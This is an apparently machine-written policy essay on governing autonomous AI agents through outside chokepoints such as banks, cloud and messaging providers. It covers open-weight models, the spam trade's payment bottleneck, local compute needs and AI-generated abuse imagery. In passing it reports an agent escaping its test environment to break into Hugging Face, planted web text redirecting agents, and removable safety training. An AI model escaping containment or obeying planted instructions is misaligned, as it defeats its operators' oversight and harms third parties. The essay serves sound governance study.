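# Which harmful activities of autonomous AI agents must pass through regulated infrastructure

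## Autonomous agents and the control that remains after a model's release

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps through software tools without a person approving each one. For example, it might book a flight or repair a fault in a program at a user's request. Most current agents run on a large language model, as chatbots do, but an agent's output goes to other software that acts on it rather than to a reader who decides what to do with it. A mistake or a malicious instruction can therefore affect people who never chose to use the system.

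Much of the work on making agents safe changes the model itself, for instance by training it to decline harmful requests. Companies that sell access to models also monitor how customers use them and close accounts that break the rules. Both protections weaken once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. This is why there is interest in downstream control, which limits what a released model can do in the world, especially through the things an agent needs from others, such as money, rented computing power and phone numbers.

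### The parts of an agent

A working agent consists of a model's weights, scaffolding, tools and credentials. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, stored in a set of computer files. Scaffolding is an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a text containing the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns a text that names the next action, such as a web search. The program then carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. Tools are the software through which the program acts, such as a browser, an email client or a way to execute code. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and card numbers that make other people's systems accept those actions.

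*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the model, its memory and the scaffolding as the agent, and the tools as part of its environment. This roughly separates what the operator (the person or organisation running the agent) can control from what depends on others. An operator who has the weights and the scaffolding can keep both on a private machine, and can run some tools there too, such as a program that edits files. But a payment tool connects to a company that can decline the payment, and a credential is useful only because someone else issued it and continues to accept it.

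Many operators can run the same model weights at once. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for one running copy with its own history, memory, tools and user. Two instances of one model may behave differently and work for different people, so identifying the model behind an incident is not enough to establish who was responsible. An instance can also start other instances and give them parts of a task, so an incident may have to be traced back through several of them.

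### What open release removes

The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights, so every turn of the loop sends a request over the internet to the developer or another company that hosts the model. The company that receives the request can refuse it, record it or suspend the account. The developer can also withdraw the model.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's provider can help trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. The victim sees the agent's messages or network traffic but cannot tell whose account is responsible, while the provider knows the account but sees only calls to the model. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, therefore plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference number in a support message. The agent passes the phrase to the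 model, and the provider searches a narrow time window in its logs to find the account. In tests with operators who made no effort to hide, this method worked almost every time. A more complex version, which relies on the meaning of the planted text rather than its exact words, still worked when operators rewrote what their agents read. Neither version helps when the model runs on the operator's own hardware, because no outside company holds the logs, and the paper excludes such agents from its scope.

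The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in a July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor all use, ban users, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge or withdraw the model. A published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Refusals hardly impeded AISI when it tested two leading open models on hacking tasks. Open weights also have benefits. A hospital or firm can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it, and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

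Companies may still be able to monitor the use of open-weight models. Running a large model takes money and engineering skill, and hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI offer these models as a service and link each call to a customer's account. Malicious operators have also continued to use closed models. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that ran an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets through Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic. The group used a model its provider could monitor because it was good and convenient. How many others will keep doing so probably depends on how good the alternatives become.

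Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score of model capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of such findings, also includes an October 2025 estimate of three months. Those figures cover models of any size. For models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag was a year or less.

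The lag also varies by skill. On hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own index of cyber skills to put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved sharply in the spring of 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still well short of the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the closed models' latest jump. If they do, and the lag holds, a closed provider's refusal delays access to a given capability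 by some months, which AISI treats as time for defenders to prepare.

### Three cases behind one harmful agent

The effect of outside control also depends on who, if anyone, operates the agent. Chocron and colleagues sort harmful agents by the operator's intent. A malicious operator deploys an agent to cause harm, as in fraud or a break-in. A legitimate operator deploys one for an ordinary purpose, but the agent exceeds its instructions because the goal was badly specified, a tool was misconfigured, or text planted on a web page redirected it. Chocron and colleagues also place agents that develop their own aims in this second category, citing the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

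Both headings cover agents with an operator whom an investigator could find and who could still intervene. Neither covers an unattended agent, which no operator supervises any longer. Its operator may have died, lost interest or lost access to the machine, while the agent keeps running on a rented server as long as somebody or something pays the bill.

A slightly extended example from Chocron and colleagues shows why the difference matters for an identity check. A gym sets up an agent to persuade members not to cancel. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates until its messages amount to harassment. The gym needed an account with a messaging company to send texts in bulk. Suppose this company asks every new customer for an identity document and a live photograph.

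The gym's owner passes the identity check in person and honestly. The check does not prevent the harassment, since she is who she claims to be and intended no harm. It becomes useful when a member complains, because the messaging company can then look up the account and telephone the owner, who also wants the messages to stop.

An identity check doesn't tell the messaging company what an agent will send. A fraudster in her place, whose agent sends false payment demands, can hold up a passport and look into a camera just as well as she can. If the passport is his own, the police have his name, but whether that deters him depends on their ability to reach him. If he has borrowed or bought someone else's identity, they have the wrong name.

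If the gym closes but its agent keeps running, the agent faces no new check while the old account stays open, and the name on file belongs to a person who may not know that anything is still active. Once the messaging company closes that account, the agent needs another one. The requirement for a live person then becomes an obstacle, because no willing human is available to meet it. The agent would have to obtain a stolen identity, hire a stand-in or find a supplier without that requirement.

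So the check mainly stops agents that have no human ally. It works against malicious operators, if at all, by deterring them or helping to trace them, and for legitimate operators it provides a contact address. These cases can also overlap, since an outsider who hijacks the gym's agent through planted text can use an account for which someone else passed the check.

### Governing agents from outside

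Chan and colleagues set out a general version of the proposal to govern agents through outside systems. They use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that influence how agents interact with the world. They compare safety training, which changes a model, to driver training, which changes the driver, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that act on all drivers regardless of training. Because agents do harm through their interactions, restricting those interactions limits the harm.

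They divide the work into three functions. Attribution ties an agent's actions to someone who can answer for them. In its basic form, which they call identity binding, a service verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or to particular actions. The identity need not be public; a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it under legal process, as internet providers do with subscribers' details. Banks already have know-your-customer (KYC) duties to establish who customers are before serving them, so whatever an agent does through a bank account can by default be traced to the account holder. Many other services have only a pseudonym for each user. The access keys that agents use today are also specific to one service, so they can't be used to link an agent's conduct across several. They therefore propose agent IDs that would work everywhere and could carry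 certificates about an agent's properties. Certificates have a poor precedent in TRUSTe, a company that vouched for websites' privacy policies. It often checked nothing, and there is evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

The second function, shaping interactions, includes separate channels for agents' traffic, which a service could shut during an incident without cutting off its human customers. It also includes oversight layers that hold back a risky action until a person or a trusted program has reviewed it, and rules for how agents communicate and make binding commitments to each other. The third function, detecting and remedying harm, relies on incident reports and on rollbacks, which undo an action. Banks use rollbacks to void fraudulent payments, but they can't reverse physical injuries.

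Most of these measures work only if the operator adopts them. An honest operator has reason to, because customers and business partners may insist on it. But a malicious operator can leave the ID off, and a website that also serves people and ordinary software cannot easily turn away every visitor without one. Chan and colleagues accept that no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs locally. They suggest that the people and services it deals with could report on it, but doubt that reports about an anonymous agent would give an investigator many leads.

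Of the three functions, attribution had advanced furthest by mid-2026. Developers were converging on identity credentials made for agents, although some popular agents still ignored even the file in which a website states what automated visitors may read. Common protocols for communication and payment between agents were emerging. Detection and remedy were the least mature. Most tools for monitoring agents as they run were built into individual systems, and shared standards for what those tools should record had only begun to appear. This weakness matters for open-weight models because an operator who controls the whole system can switch off the monitoring inside it.

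That operator has no such power over a bank or a cloud company. Chan and colleagues exclude the services that an agent needs to run, such as cloud computing, from their definition of agent infrastructure. For downstream control, those services matter at least as much as IDs and protocols, because an operator can remove an agent's ID but not a resource that the activity requires. Anything an activity needs that the operator's own machine cannot supply is an outside dependency. A dependency offers a chokepoint only if it leads to a company that can see and refuse the request, and if it has no cheap substitute. Other dependencies lead to sellers who don't vet their customers, or to resources that an agent can steal. Some harmful activities may need only an ordinary internet connection, in which case checks at banks and cloud companies will not stop them. Whether control can outlast a model's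 release therefore depends on what an agent must get from others to carry out each kind of harm.

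## What makes an outside dependency a chokepoint

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) describes a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt misconduct by withholding support from the wrongdoer. An auditor, for instance, can decline to sign the accounts that a company needs to sell shares. Kraakman asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might have been able to prevent but neither committed nor chiefly profited from. The question arises for accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and for employers who hire people with no right to work.

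Kraakman argued that a legal duty on gatekeepers makes sense only where practicable penalties fail to deter serious misconduct and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it. The duty then works if gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer, and if the law can get them to detect it at reasonable cost. Penalties often fail to deter misconduct involving open-weight agents, because the operator may be out of reach or may no longer be supervising the agent. The condition about market alternatives is harder to meet, because one auditor's refusal achieves little if the company can find another who will sign.

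Some services have few alternatives because newcomers to a network tend to connect where many others already are, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes this pattern in its study of how states use global economic networks to coerce each other. One hub is SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that belonged to one New York bank. They wanted faster and safer messages and had no plan to build a tool of control. By 2016 some 11,000 financial institutions used SWIFT, and a bank that left would have cut itself off from most of the others.

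Farrell and Newman distinguish two powers that a state can gain from authority over a hub. The panopticon effect lets it learn what others are doing from the information that passes through the hub, and the chokepoint effect lets it cut them off. A state can have one power without the other. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could use both as long as they agreed. In internet communications, the United States could make the large companies hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order them to exclude another country. The theory doesn't cover commodities that many suppliers sell without any shared network, a limit that matters for agents.

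Sanctions often work through threats, since a government that fears exclusion may change its policy to keep its access. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, therefore defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it brings. A company that closes a fraudster's account isn't bargaining, so the closure itself has to make the fraud harder or less profitable, and what the fraudster can do next matters more.

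### Five tests

The two accounts together suggest five tests for a chokepoint.

1. The activity needs the resource. If it can go ahead without the resource, a refusal is at most a nuisance.
2. Few providers supply it. A rule that must reach thousands of sellers will miss some of them.
3. The providers can see the misuse, or can learn of it soon enough to act.
4. They can refuse. They need the technical means, a legal right or duty to use it, and a way to do so without cutting off large numbers of innocent customers.
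5. No substitute is cheap. Substitutes include foreign suppliers, unregulated suppliers and theft.

A dependency must pass all five tests to be a chokepoint, however concentrated it is. About 300 undersea cables carry 97% of the internet traffic between continents, according to figures Farrell and Newman cite. In 2008 a ship's anchor severed two of them off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. But a cable company that wanted to stop one harmful agent would first have to separate that agent's traffic from everyone else's. Cutting the cable would stop the agent but also disconnect several countries.

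American courts and legislators have long worried about this kind of collateral damage. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, argues that intermediaries that carry, host or index other people's content made lighter regulation possible, because the law could use them to curtail the worst online harms. A hosting company can remove one customer's site and leave the rest running.

A resource can come from very few companies and still be easy to replace, so the tests on providers and substitutes measure different things. The first counts the companies a rule would have to reach today. The second also includes companies that don't yet serve wrongdoers but would, and entirely different ways of doing the same job.

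### How much an activity needs a resource

An activity strictly needs a resource if it cannot happen without it. Selling counterfeit watches by post strictly needs watches, which neither software nor stolen passwords can replace. Even this need depends on how one describes the activity. A shop that takes the money and ships nothing needs no watches, but it is committing a different fraud. Such a shop may not last long. *Click Trajectories*, a study of the trade behind spam email (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011), notes that cheated buyers reverse their card payments, which endangers the shop's relationship with its payment processors.

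Other resources are necessary only at scale. One person can send fifty threatening emails from a private mailbox, but sending fifty million would require many accounts or machines, since mail providers block anyone who sends that much from one place. Controlling access to those accounts and machines therefore limits the volume. This is valuable against fraud, where the damage grows with the number of people reached, but much less so against an intrusion into a single hospital, where one success may be enough.

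An outside dependency can also be merely convenient. The espionage group that used Claude Code could have run an open model privately instead. If that model could have done the work equally well, a refusal would have done little more than make the group switch. Claude Code was closer to a necessity if the open model would have failed at most of the intrusions. The classification can therefore change as open models improve, even if the activity stays the same.

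How often offenders use a resource is poor evidence of how much they need it. Only 0.36% of the spam-advertised web addresses that Levchenko and colleagues collected used a bare numerical address instead of a domain name, although browsers accept both. Domain names were thus almost universal in the trade, but their prevalence doesn't show how many shops would have closed without them.

### What a check learns, and when

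Besides checking a customer's identity, a company can check the customer's conduct through transaction monitoring, content scanning or order screening. In the gym example, a conduct check might have caught the harassing messages, but only if the messaging company had read them or noticed an unusual pattern.

Checks on conduct also vary in how much they reveal. Each card payment carries a code for the kind of business that receives it, and Visa fines banks whose merchants disguise risky goods under the wrong code. When Levchenko and colleagues bought from spam-advertised shops, all their software purchases carried the code for software stores, and 85% of their pharmacy purchases carried the one for pharmacies. So the banks had information about what their customers sold, but the code could not show that the software was pirated. Someone had to visit the shop or buy from it to learn that.

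A check made before the harm can prevent it, but one made afterwards can only reduce the offender's gain or help trace it. The same company may do either, depending on the activity. If a bank declines a card payment for counterfeit pills, the sale fails before the buyer loses money or takes any pills. If it blocks a ransom payment after an extortionist has locked a hospital's files, the extortionist is not paid, but the files stay locked. An identity check at sign-up comes before any harm but often helps only afterwards.

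A check that comes after the harm can still prevent future harm if operators expect it. An extortionist who doubts that the money will arrive has less reason to begin. Such a check does not deter someone who wants the files destroyed.

### The cheapest remaining route

Two equally strict checks can have different effects, depending on what the alternatives cost. Suppose a harmful activity earns 100 and costs 20 by the ordinary route, for a profit of 80, and a new check closes that route. If the cheapest alternative costs 35, profit falls to 65 and the activity continues. If it costs 110, the operator would lose 10 by continuing, so a profit-seeking operator stops.

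An operator will continue an activity worth V to him as long as V exceeds the cost of the cheapest route still open. Tightening any other route has no effect. If one route costs 35 and another costs 110, raising the second to 200 changes nothing for the operator. Making the most careful banks even more careful may therefore achieve nothing while operators can still use a careless one. Theft is also a route, and its effort and risk count in the same way as the price of a purchase.

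Delay in replacing a supplier adds to the operator's cost. Levchenko and colleagues measure the damage to a spam business as the price of replacing a lost resource plus the revenue lost in the meantime. Suppose the activity earns its 100 over four weeks and the operator loses one of those weeks looking for a new supplier. Earnings fall to 75, and profit using the route that costs 35 falls to 40. A defender who can close routes faster than the operator can replace them may end the activity even if the operator can afford each replacement.

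The chance of punishment also raises the cost of a route. Suppose the ordinary route stays open and costs 20, but carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty worth 300. The expected penalty is 30, so the route effectively costs 50, and the operator switches to one that costs 35, assuming it leaves no trail. A harsher penalty has no further effect because he has already switched. If the agent is unattended, there may be nobody to punish, in which case the possibility of tracing adds nothing to the cost.

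Operators also differ in what they stand to gain. Someone who earns only 30 from the same activity makes 10 by the ordinary route and would lose 5 by the next, so a check that barely affects a large operator stops him. Denton relies on this reasoning in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* when he says that enforcement need not be perfect as long as it adds adequate friction. In the example, adequate friction means an added cost of more than 80 for the large operator and more than 10 for the small one. A state or a fanatic may value the result far more than any money it brings in, so friction that ruins a business might not stop them.

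### The spam trade as a test case

Levchenko and colleagues studied an illegal trade in roughly these terms, to find the stage where spammers had the fewest alternatives and would find it most costly to switch. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam. Their software visited enough sites to cover the domains behind 98% of those addresses and recorded where each site had its name and its servers. They then focused on shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

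Grouping pages with similar content linked 69,002 domain names to 45 affiliate programs. An affiliate program supplies page designs and arranges payment and delivery for many shops, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30 to 50%.

A single order could involve companies in half a dozen countries. In one case, a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a domain registered through reg.ru, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. A machine in Turkey served the payment page, and a bank in Azerbaijan received the money. Ten days later, a package arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

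Software could trace the names and servers, but identifying the bank required a purchase. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified the bank acting for the shop. Of these attempts, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The 76 authorised payments involved only 13 banks.

| Stage | Concentration found in 2010 | How easily a seller could replace it |
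|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars; names for under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of hijacked machines; abuse-tolerant hosting from $30 a month |
| Merchant banking | Three banks handled over 95% of the trade, weighted by spam volume | Few willing banks; set-up fees, withheld funds and days or weeks of checks |
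| Supply of goods | 13 suppliers of physical goods | Suppliers probably plentiful |

The purchases turned up 13 banks and 13 suppliers of physical goods, but Levchenko and colleagues regarded only the banks as a bottleneck. A spammer who lost a hosting machine could rent another almost at once, even though over 80% of the spam led to sites on just 100 internet addresses. Getting a new merchant account took longer because it meant dealing with a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. Some middlemen offered to front for a merchant, but the researchers found none who would provide a working account in less than five days.

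The 95% figure assumes that all the shops in a program used the same bank, because the researchers did not buy from every domain. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two exceptions. The researchers also used only Visa cards, though Mastercard was the only other network with enough Western customers to matter to the trade. The study measured how hard the banks would be to replace but did not try to shut any of them off.

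The researchers kept placing orders for four months afterwards. Many programs still used the same bank, and most that switched moved to another bank in the original set. The only new one was Bank Standard in Azerbaijan, and Levchenko and colleagues took the lack of others as a sign that few banks were available. RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, whose shops accounted for about 59% of the spam volume in the original study, all appear to have moved to Bank Standard around the same day in January 2011. A fixed list of banks based on the autumn's purchases would therefore not have been enough, because it would have lacked Bank Standard until somebody bought from one of these programs again.

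Their proposal took account of this. They doubted that pressure on the merchants' banks would work quickly, or that the sales were illegal in all the countries where those banks were based. They suggested instead that the American banks that issued the buyers' cards could refuse certain kinds of online payment to any bank known to serve the spam trade. A modest number of test purchases would keep the list of those banks current. The defenders would then move faster than the spammers, because updating a list takes less time than opening a merchant account. There was a precedent, since American card issuers already blocked some payments for online gambling.

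A later study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), tracked the banking relationships of counterfeit medicine and software sellers over two years, while brand owners and card networks were trying to disrupt their payments. McCoy, who had also worked on the earlier study, said in a talk that year that the banking relationship was the bottleneck of the business and that payment intervention was hugely effective when done correctly, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Payment Processing and Unlicensed Online Pharmacies*. The sums were substantial, with RX-Promotion alone taking $7.8 million in six months of 2010. McCoy was advocating a method he had helped develop. The switch to Bank Standard suggests that doing it correctly means continuing to buy from the sellers and acting on what the purchases reveal before they change banks again.

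### From spam shops to agents

Like the spam shops, an agent that sells counterfeit goods to the public would need a bank to accept its payments, because customers would still expect to pay by card. The 2011 findings probably apply to this kind of activity, although the banks, prices and delays need to be measured again. The method of tracing a real activity from start to finish and working out what the operator would lose from a refusal at each stage applies more widely.

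Payment was a chokepoint for spam because spammers needed to collect money from ordinary consumers. Espionage, sabotage and harassment don't need paying customers. They may require money only for supplies, and an operator who already has the hardware, or steals it, may have little to buy. Investigators also lose their best tool, the test purchase. They could identify a pharmacy's bank by ordering pills, but a covert intrusion offers nothing for them to buy.

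Agents may also make it easier to switch providers. The banking stage was a chokepoint partly because switching took tedious work, such as finding a willing provider, preparing documents and answering questions. An agent could do much of this work cheaply and apply to many providers at once. It can't shorten a mandatory waiting period or recover the funds that a processor holds back as security, and it may fail a check that requires a person to appear. Requirements for money, time or physical presence are therefore likely to remain barriers for longer than paperwork.

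Waiting periods are least effective against short activities. A shop that goes a week without a merchant account loses a week's sales, but an agent that needs a server for only one night may finish before anyone notices that it should have been refused one.

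## What an agent can do with its own machine and a network connection

An operator who owns a suitable computer does not have to rent a server. Refusals by banks or cloud companies affect only activities that need more than that computer and an ordinary internet connection, so what an agent can do with those two things is the baseline for judging every outside dependency. The baseline depends first on which models fit in the computer's memory.

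### The memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs, preferably in the fast memory of a graphics card. The space they take follows from a simple formula:

bytes for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and the bits per parameter determine how precisely the computer stores each one. Many developers publish their models at 16 bits. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits shrinks a model to a quarter of its 16-bit size, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs 15 GB, which fits on one good consumer graphics card.

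The largest open models are far bigger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Open Models Are Catching Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post by ZimaSpace, which makes home servers.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that holds the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
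| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 525 GB | Seven data-centre processors with 80 GB each |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Eighteen data-centre processors with 80 GB each |

Newer data-centre processors have more memory, so fewer of them would do.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and an agent's text grows with every turn of the loop. A typical 30-billion-parameter model might have 48 layers and store 1,024 values per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes per value, that is about 98 kB per token, so a record of 100,000 tokens adds almost 10 GB. The weights and this working memory together take about 25 GB, which is slightly too much for a 24 GB card but fits easily on a 32 GB one. An operator with the smaller card can have the scaffolding shorten the record.

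Ordinary computer memory can also hold the weights, but it is slower. To produce each token, the processor has to read all the weights the model uses for it. At 1,000 GB per second, roughly the speed of a good graphics card, it can read 15 GB of weights about 67 times a second, which limits output to about 67 tokens a second. At 75 GB per second, a plausible speed for a desktop computer's main memory, the limit is 5 tokens a second. That is slow for a person waiting for an answer, but an agent left running for ten hours could still produce up to 180,000 tokens. For much of what follows, an operator needs a fast graphics card only to produce more tokens in the same time.

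Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. This speeds up the output, but the computer still has to store all the weights.

### What models of each size can do

AISI's hacking tests, described earlier, are the best evidence on large open models. GLM-5.2 was only months behind the closed models in those tests, but it doesn't fit on a gaming graphics card, so an operator who wants that ability has to buy, rent or hijack the equivalent of a small server.

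For models that do fit on one card, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the lag behind the best models was 6 to 12 months on an Nvidia RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500. If that lag still held in October 2026, one card could run models about as capable as the best from October 2025 to April 2026. This probably overstates how capable they would be as agents. The estimate used science and general-knowledge exams, people's votes on chatbot answers and an aggregate index, all of which are weak measures of whether a model can finish a long task. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

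A small difference in reliability compounds over many steps. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of attempts, while a model at 95% finishes fewer than 1%. Real agents do better because they can notice some errors and try again. Even so, a small local model is much better suited to short tasks that it can repeat freely, such as drafting messages or sorting files, than to a long intrusion in which one mistake alerts the victim.

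Small models may come to match today's large ones. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. The card has 32 GB of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits, so the forecast depends on a future model matching GLM-5.2 with far fewer parameters. Osman called his estimate conservative, though he runs a company and advocates local AI.

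### Making and distributing

A local model can make harmful material without further help, but someone then usually has to send it to a victim or a buyer. The table separates these two steps for four kinds of harm.

| Harm | What the operator needs from outside first | What the machine can do alone | First outside contact afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | A model, and photographs unless the operator took them | Produce the images | Posting, sending or selling them |
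| Fraudulent text and cloned voices | A model, and a recording of the voice | Write the messages and produce the speech | The email, message or call to the victim |
| Malicious code | A model, and often a copy of the software it targets | Write and test the code | Delivery to someone else's system |
| Analysis of personal data | A model, and the stolen or scraped data | Sort, link and summarise the records | A threat, an impersonation or a sale |

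The initial downloads rarely give anyone a reason to refuse them. People download open models for ordinary work, and Fortune (2026) notes that a child's photo on a school soccer team's web page could be source material for abuse. A request for that page looks the same whether it comes from a grandparent or an offender. Stolen data is different because someone has to break in or buy it, and a check at that stage would come before the data is analyzed.

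Delivery limits the volume of fraudulent text much more than writing does. At 50 tokens a second, a local model writes a 250-token message in five seconds, or 17,280 a day. No private mailbox could send that many, so the fraudster depends on email and phone companies for delivery, though they play no part in writing the messages. A cloned voice also needs a phone line or a messaging account to reach anyone, and each conversation occupies that line until it ends.

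An agent may not need such an account to deliver malicious code, since it can exploit a flaw in the victim's system using only a network connection. The operator can also test the code privately on copies of the target software, so the attack may be the first sign of the code outside the machine.

The labour needed to analyse personal data used to protect many victims of a breach, because nobody would read 100,000 stolen emails to find the few worth using for blackmail. At 400 tokens each, those emails contain 40 million tokens. A graphics card processes input faster than it generates text, and one that processes 2,000 input tokens a second would finish in about five and a half hours. No company sees this work, and a later check can only stop or trace what the operator does with the results.

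### Sexual images and the limits of counting them

Making a sexual image of a real person is itself a harm. The person loses control of their likeness, and survivors of past abuse describe distress at the mere prospect that someone will manipulate the old images. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult is also a crime in Britain, as two government ministers noted in a letter about further legislation (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). A check on distribution therefore comes too late to prevent part of the harm.

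Offenders already generate child sexual abuse material on their own machines. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models that run offline as their "tool of choice". The foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, reports that ordinary consumer laptops and desktops are enough to adapt a model to a particular child's likeness. The adapted files are small and easy to copy. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 adapted models on a single dark web forum.

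Offenders on these forums advise each other against cloud services because they fear that the company could identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services. Monitoring by closed providers therefore mainly pushes offenders to local models. These are some months behind in image quality, but the Internet Watch Foundation expects the gap to narrow. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists the anonymity of locally run models among the circumstances that may make offending more likely.

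The figures have risen sharply but unevenly. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. Still images therefore fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. They then rose again, with analysts assessing 6,310 illegal still images in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

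Offenders probably didn't make a third fewer images in 2025 and then increase production again. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that the totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that open video models became more widely available in 2025, which makes a real increase in videos plausible. The figures include only material that offenders distributed and analysts found, so they omit anything that stays on a private computer or moves through encrypted channels and are a minimum for production.

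Reports from victims have the same limitation. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software. The reports also leave out any images that the children don't know about.

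Outside companies have more opportunities to intervene when abuse material is distributed than when it is made. Dark web users often share material and techniques freely, but sellers on the open web advertise their material and need a way to collect money. GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime, describes a platform uncovered in Operation Cumberland where criminal groups could buy AI-generated abuse material without needing the skill to make it. Such a business needs hosting and payment services, which a person making images for himself does not.

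### What rules on the tools can reach

Since no company observes local production, lawmakers have targeted the tools used for it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became British law on 29 April, creates an offence of making or adapting an image generator for child sexual abuse material. As the bill stood in March, the offence also covered possessing or supplying one. The act also bans tools for making fake nude images of adults, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the child abuse image-generator offence as "prospective" on 25 August, meaning it was not yet in force.

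A ban on possession applies to a file on a private computer even if the file never leaves that computer. The police still have to find it, usually through some other lead. Britain's National Crime Agency says that it and police forces arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse of all kinds, so such leads exist. The figure doesn't show how often they expose someone who only made images at home.

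From 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act will prohibit companies from supplying AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems designed for this purpose. It also covers systems where such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards. Negotiators exempted developers with effective safeguards to avoid banning general-purpose models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

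That exemption is hard to apply to open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter every request, but users can strip the safeguards from a model they've downloaded. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether a removable safeguard is effective. If they decide it isn't, some developers may stop publishing image models in Europe or remove certain abilities before release. Neither step would affect copies people already have.

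The European Parliament's *AI Act* also applies the ban to "deployers" who use a system for the forbidden purpose, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes such images for private use therefore falls under national criminal law, which varies. The Internet Watch Foundation reported in March 2026 that no US federal law explicitly criminalised abuse image-generators, and that one district court had held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material.

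Rules on tools can still reduce the number of offenders, because they give app stores and model-sharing sites a reason to remove easy-to-use products. Removing them hinders people with little skill or commitment, such as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, much more than a determined offender who already has the files on his disk.

### What an internet provider can see

An agent that has made something locally still needs a connection to send it, and almost every connection runs through a provider with legal duties. The provider can't see what the traffic is for, which limits its usefulness as a chokepoint, even though a household may have only two or three providers to choose from.

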